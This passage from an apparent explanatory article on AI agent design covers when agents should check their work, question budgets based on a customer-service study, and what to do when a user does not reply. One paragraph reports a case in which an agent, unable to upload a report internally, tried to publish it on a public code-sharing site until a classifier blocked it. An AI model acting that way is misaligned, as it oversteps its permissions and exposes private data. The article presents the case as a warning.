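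In the model, a check also finds any mistake that exists, but participants in the earlier study missed an existing mistake in five of 40 trials. A missed mistake would be worse under the model's schedule than the calculation suggests, because the user would treat the wrong steps as verified and start any later diagnosis after them. The agent made a mistake in six of these participants' seven tasks, and people checking for rarer mistakes would probably miss a larger share of them.

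The model accounts for time but leaves out harm that can't be undone. A system should therefore always check before a step that would be hard to reverse, however reliable the agent is, and follow the schedule for all other steps.

### Interruption budgets

Agents also interrupt people to ask what they want. An interruption budget caps how many of these questions an agent can ask during a task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets on eight language models in four customer-service settings, including online shopping and airline bookings. Another language model played the user, starting with a vague request and giving details only when asked.

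The budget covers only discretionary questions, not identity checks or confirmations that the company's rules require. Once the agent has used up its budget, the system blocks further discretionary questions and the agent carries on without asking.

Zhang and colleagues scored each question from one to three for how much of the user's attention it takes. Every question gets one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could look up the answer. A language model rated both. Two people then compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the judgements where they saw a difference, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring.

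| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Agents with question budgets kept 86% to 94% of the task reward, a score for how well they completed the task. These figures understate the effect of budgets, because agents earned most of the reward without asking anything. A budget of one question removed about half of the gain from asking questions. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much users dislike being interrupted. With a budget of three, each unit of attention saved lowered the score by only about two points out of 100.

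Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. It worked better to have the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, which reduced the demand by a further 13% at the same budget, with little loss of reward. Without the record, checking lowered the reward for the same demand on attention.

The best budget varied by model. For a user willing to give up three points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a budget of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Budgets worked less well on research tasks, where the user held up to 20 hidden clues. Limits of one to eight questions cut the attention cost of these tasks by only 16% and lowered the score by about three points.

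Agents can also ask too little, and a budget doesn't fix that. In the shopping task, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the requirements that the simulated shopper hadn't mentioned at first.

The users were simulated, so they never got tired or annoyed, or started clicking through questions. The study therefore shows what agents lose when they ask less, but not whether people would answer the remaining questions more carefully, which is the main reason to expect a question budget to improve safety. Questions were also less useful when simulated users volunteered more information. With one question allowed, checking questions against the record raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when users gave only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions.

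A budget of this kind suits questions about preferences, such as which of two hotels the user likes, because an agent that has run out of questions can sensibly guess the answer. It shouldn't guess whether it may delete a database, so approval requests for dangerous actions should stay outside the budget, as the required confirmations did in the experiment.

### When nobody answers

A person may be asleep, in a meeting or ignoring the agent when an escalation arrives. If the user didn't respond to LookOut's offer of help, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if the user was more likely to want help, or if it heard them say something like "hmm". Withdrawing was harmless because the user could still open the calendar. Many agents can't drop a request as easily, because the rest of the task may depend on the answer.

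An agent has four main options other than acting without an answer.

| Response | When it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay costs little | A deadline passes |
| Refuse to take the action | Acting wrongly would be worse than not acting | The task remains unfinished |
| Continue with reversible work | Other steps don't depend on the answer, or the agent can undo them | Later work rests on a wrong guess |
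| Pass the request to another person | The decision is urgent and someone else can judge it | The other person knows too little |

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it should delete some old customer records. A wrong deletion would cost £10,000, and leaving the records in place until the next day would cost £20. Deleting them now would cost £1,000 on average, so the agent should wait. If it is allowed to archive the records instead, and restoring them would cost £50, archiving them now would cost only £5 on average. The agent could then finish most of the job without taking the action that needed approval.

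This kind of calculation can help an agent choose among actions it already has permission to take. It shouldn't replace required approval, because the agent may overestimate its own accuracy. Silence isn't evidence of agreement either, because a person who hasn't seen the request would be silent even if it were dangerous.

Waiting works better when people plan for it. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro has research agents work overnight to produce finished code changes, which engineers review in the morning. The engineers don't have to answer during the night because the changes can wait for their review. For more urgent requests, an AI can use bounded deferral.

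Looking for another way to continue a task can be riskier than waiting for a reply. In a case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. An agent that gets no reply to an escalation could make the same kind of mistake if it treats every alternative as acceptable. It should consider only alternatives that stay within its existing permissions and can be undone.

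Passing a request to a colleague adds the wait in their queue to the delay, and the colleague may know less about the task. In the earlier example, a review costs c and a mistake costs 50c. If an action is 90% likely to be right, the expected cost of a mistake is 5c, so a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of mistakes. A colleague who approves every request wouldn't meet that standard. Passing the task to a stronger AI model may be quicker, but the model can't approve an action on the user's behalf unless the user or their organisation has authorised it to.

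The person who sets up the agent should decide in advance what it will do if nobody replies, and the request should state this. For example, "If you don't reply by 3 p.m., the records will stay where they are" lets the user decide whether the message can wait. For risky actions, the default should be the outcome that is easiest to reverse, so that a user who misses the message loses time rather than data.
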